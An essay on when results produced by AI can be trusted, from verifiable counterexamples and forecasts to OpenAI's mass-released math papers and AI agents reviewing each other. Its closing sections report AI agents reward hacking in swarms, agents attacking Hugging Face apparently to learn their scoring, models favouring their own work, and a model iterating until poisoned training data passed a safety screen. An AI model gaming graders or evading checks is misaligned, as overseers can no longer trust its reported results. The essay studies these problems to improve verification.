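Results are easiest to accept when anyone can check them directly. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes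 the original.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To confirm such a counterexample, a reader can calculate the map's Jacobian determinant and then find two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

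A check like this justifies complete acceptance, no matter how trustworthy the source is. But few claims can be checked this way. If the conjecture had been true, no single map could have proved it. The counterexample also has no bearing on the two-dimensional case, and it is only slight evidence that Fable's next result will be correct.

Other results take some work to repeat. Widely used American standards for digital signatures include elliptic curves generated from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency of picking seeds that gave curves it could break. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had taken under half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a clock. People had been trying to reconstruct a joke phrase that an agency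 employee remembered. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

This reproduction is far stronger evidence than a second run of a program usually is. If the clock could have shown any of four billion values, the chance that one of them would produce a given 160-bit seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁸. A bug might lead two people to the same wrong answer, but it is very unlikely to make them both produce the published seed. So we can be almost certain where the numbers came from, however the model arrived at the idea.

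We can be less certain about the agency's motives. Someone could have run the generator with many seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve, and rerunning it would not reveal this. The discovery makes a hidden weakness much less plausible but does not rule one out.

A forecast can be checked against what happens, although it cannot be reproduced in this way. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), compared it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better than the center did, by as much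 as 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

That record gives a forecaster good reason to put a lot of weight on the model's next forecast without knowing how the model works. But the record shows only average performance, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong together, so a season with hundreds of forecasts may amount to only a dozen or so separate tests. The model could also fail badly on a storm unlike any in the record. For these reasons, it makes sense that people still make the final call.

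A track record also doesn't show what would have happened without the AI. For example, clinics that adopt new software may have better radiologists to begin with. A randomised trial addresses this by deciding at random when the AI is used. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

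The trial gives a health service good grounds to adopt this procedure, even though nobody can say exactly why the software flags a particular image. The radiologists in the trial worked with the software, so the results don't support removing them. Results might also be worse with a later version of the software or in a population with different patterns of disease. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

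### OpenAI's October papers

Results from forecasts and screening arrive steadily whether or not anybody reads the AI's reasoning. Most theorems don't produce outcomes like these, which made OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems hard to judge. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them.

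About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Buzzard's count on Xena. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Some of the code covers less than the paper does. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

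OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had a Lean version. By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

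Two of the most important results show how uneven the evidence was. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis had a formal proof whose statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. The other result concerns equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, and the new result extends this to solutions in fractions. Its proof takes 62 pages and depends on two other papers from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Even a reader who checked all 62 pages would have had to take those two papers on trust.

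The share of published results that are wrong also depends on how many problems were tried. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000. Suppose it really solved 336 of them, and each of the others had a 1% chance of producing a wrong proof convincing enough to publish. It would then have produced about 37 wrong results, or a tenth of the total. The true figure may be far lower, but even if a process rarely goes wrong on any one problem, a noticeable share of its published results can be wrong if it tries thousands of hard problems and its owner publishes only the apparent successes.

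### A hundred papers a day

A year before the release, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagined an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. The other has a subtle error, perhaps a misplaced minus sign. Kontorovich would not rely on such a system. Finding the flawed paper would mean reading all 100, which might be almost as much work as writing them, and he could still miss the error. He would much prefer an AI that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formal proof and a formal statement that he could read himself.

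Small error rates compound when results build on one another. Suppose a theorem relies on 50 papers that no one has read, each with a 99% chance of being sound. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, which is poor support for a theorem.

Kontorovich goes further, saying that better accuracy would not help because in mathematics "a non-zero error rate creates an unusable tool". That is too strict. At 99.999% accuracy, one of the rates he considers, there would be a 99.95% chance that all 50 papers were sound. We can be that sure of very few published theorems, and even formal proofs depend on checkers that occasionally have bugs.

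The human literature doesn't reach 99% either. In Gehrunger's older sample of preprints, about 6% needed a central claim reworked. At that rate the chance that 50 papers all escape is around 5%. (Authors could repair many of those papers, but the same may be true of the AI's.)

Kontorovich answers that readers can tell which human papers to trust by how clearly the author writes, whether the techniques are standard, and how carefully the paper treats awkward cases. A hundred papers a day from one source would all look alike. He also quotes Buzzard, who is less inclined to read a paper closely if its author "believed that what they are writing is plausible" rather than true.

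He is right that polish is no longer a useful sign that an argument works. A human author who handles the awkward cases well has probably thought about them, while an AI may write equally smooth prose whether or not the argument works. But people can also sort papers by testing a claim numerically, looking for a second proof by a different method, or checking whether anything built on the claim leads to a contradiction. And the human signals are not that good, since readers missed the false step in Walter's 1986 paper for forty years.

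Mathematicians also seldom need 50 unread papers at once. Someone who needs one lemma can read its proof, and will read it more critically knowing that it came from a machine. A 99% reliable hint that a claim is true would be very useful to someone deciding whether to spend a month trying to prove it. Kontorovich grants that the output would be worth searching for ideas, so the disagreement is mostly about which results mathematicians may build on without reading them.

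Formal proofs for only some of the papers would help. If 22 of the 50 had sound formal proofs of their main theorems, the chance that the other 28 are all sound would be 75%. With 45 formalised, the chance that the remaining five are all sound would be 95%. It makes sense to start with the papers that others depend on most.

Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code in OpenAI's release were withdrawn. That is a failure rate just under 1%, about the same as that of Kontorovich's imaginary machine. The true rate may be higher, because this one counts only the errors people had found, and few of the papers can have had a careful reading by then. The withdrawals also show that errors in such a collection are not independent. If errors tend to occur in groups of papers, the chance that all 50 are sound is higher than 60%, but one mistake can invalidate several results.

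### When copies of a model agree

People who cannot read hundreds of papers will be tempted to have AI read them. In the experiment behind *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, AI agents worked for weeks on problems in optimisation and physical science, and a fresh agent reviewed every result. The two researchers who ran the experiment had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. The support for the remaining results was mostly one agent's approval of another's work.

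A fresh agent can catch some of the first agent's mistakes because it has not seen the reasoning behind them. But it usually runs on the same model or a closely related one. Kontorovich explains that a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, and that a chatbot then picks among them, often at random. Two copies of a model that receive the same question therefore differ only in these random picks. Repeating the question corrects for unlucky picks but not for mistakes in the probabilities.

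Copies of a model can share a blind spot, as human checkers can, but to an extreme degree. If eleven copies vote on whether a lemma is true, and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. But if the lemma touches on a misconception the model acquired in training, so that each copy has an 80% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 99% of the time. A reader who sees nine copies agree cannot tell which case it is.

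A model may also be biased towards its own work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave recent models tasks from its own office and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A model with that preference will be too lenient when it reviews papers written by its copies.

Letting agents discuss the work is not a reliable fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not consistently help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. This may lend some support to Koskinen, since putting one agent in charge resembles giving a person responsibility, although it does not make the agent accountable.

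### Systems that learn to pass the test

Agreement is even weaker evidence if the system has learned to win approval. Reinforcement learning can reward a false proof that gets past a kernel, and a person or model that only skims a long argument is far easier to fool. As a model gets better at fooling its grader, the grader's approval becomes weaker evidence that the result is correct.

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Seeing it rejected did little to prevent cheating. In networks of 256 agents,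 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A thousand agents may therefore all report success because cheating spread among them.

In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. The attack shows that a score can be worthless if the AI being scored could access the scoring system. It is not evidence that any of the October papers contains a deliberate trick, and the usual safeguards had been intentionally loosened for these tests.

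Repeated attempts can defeat a grader even when no one can tamper with it. For *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would make a small model misbehave but would pass a safety screen. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded. An AI referee could fail in the same way if authors may resubmit a paper until the referee finds nothing wrong.

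Outside checks are most informative when the system could not have been trained on them. Next year's hurricanes are a fair test of a forecasting model because they have not formed when developers train it. Mathematicians could create a similar test for AI referees by planting errors in sound papers and keeping the list from the developers. Toda's test also used papers with known mistakes. The share of planted errors that a referee missed would give readers a rough idea of how far to trust its clean reports, at least for the kinds of errors that people thought to plant.
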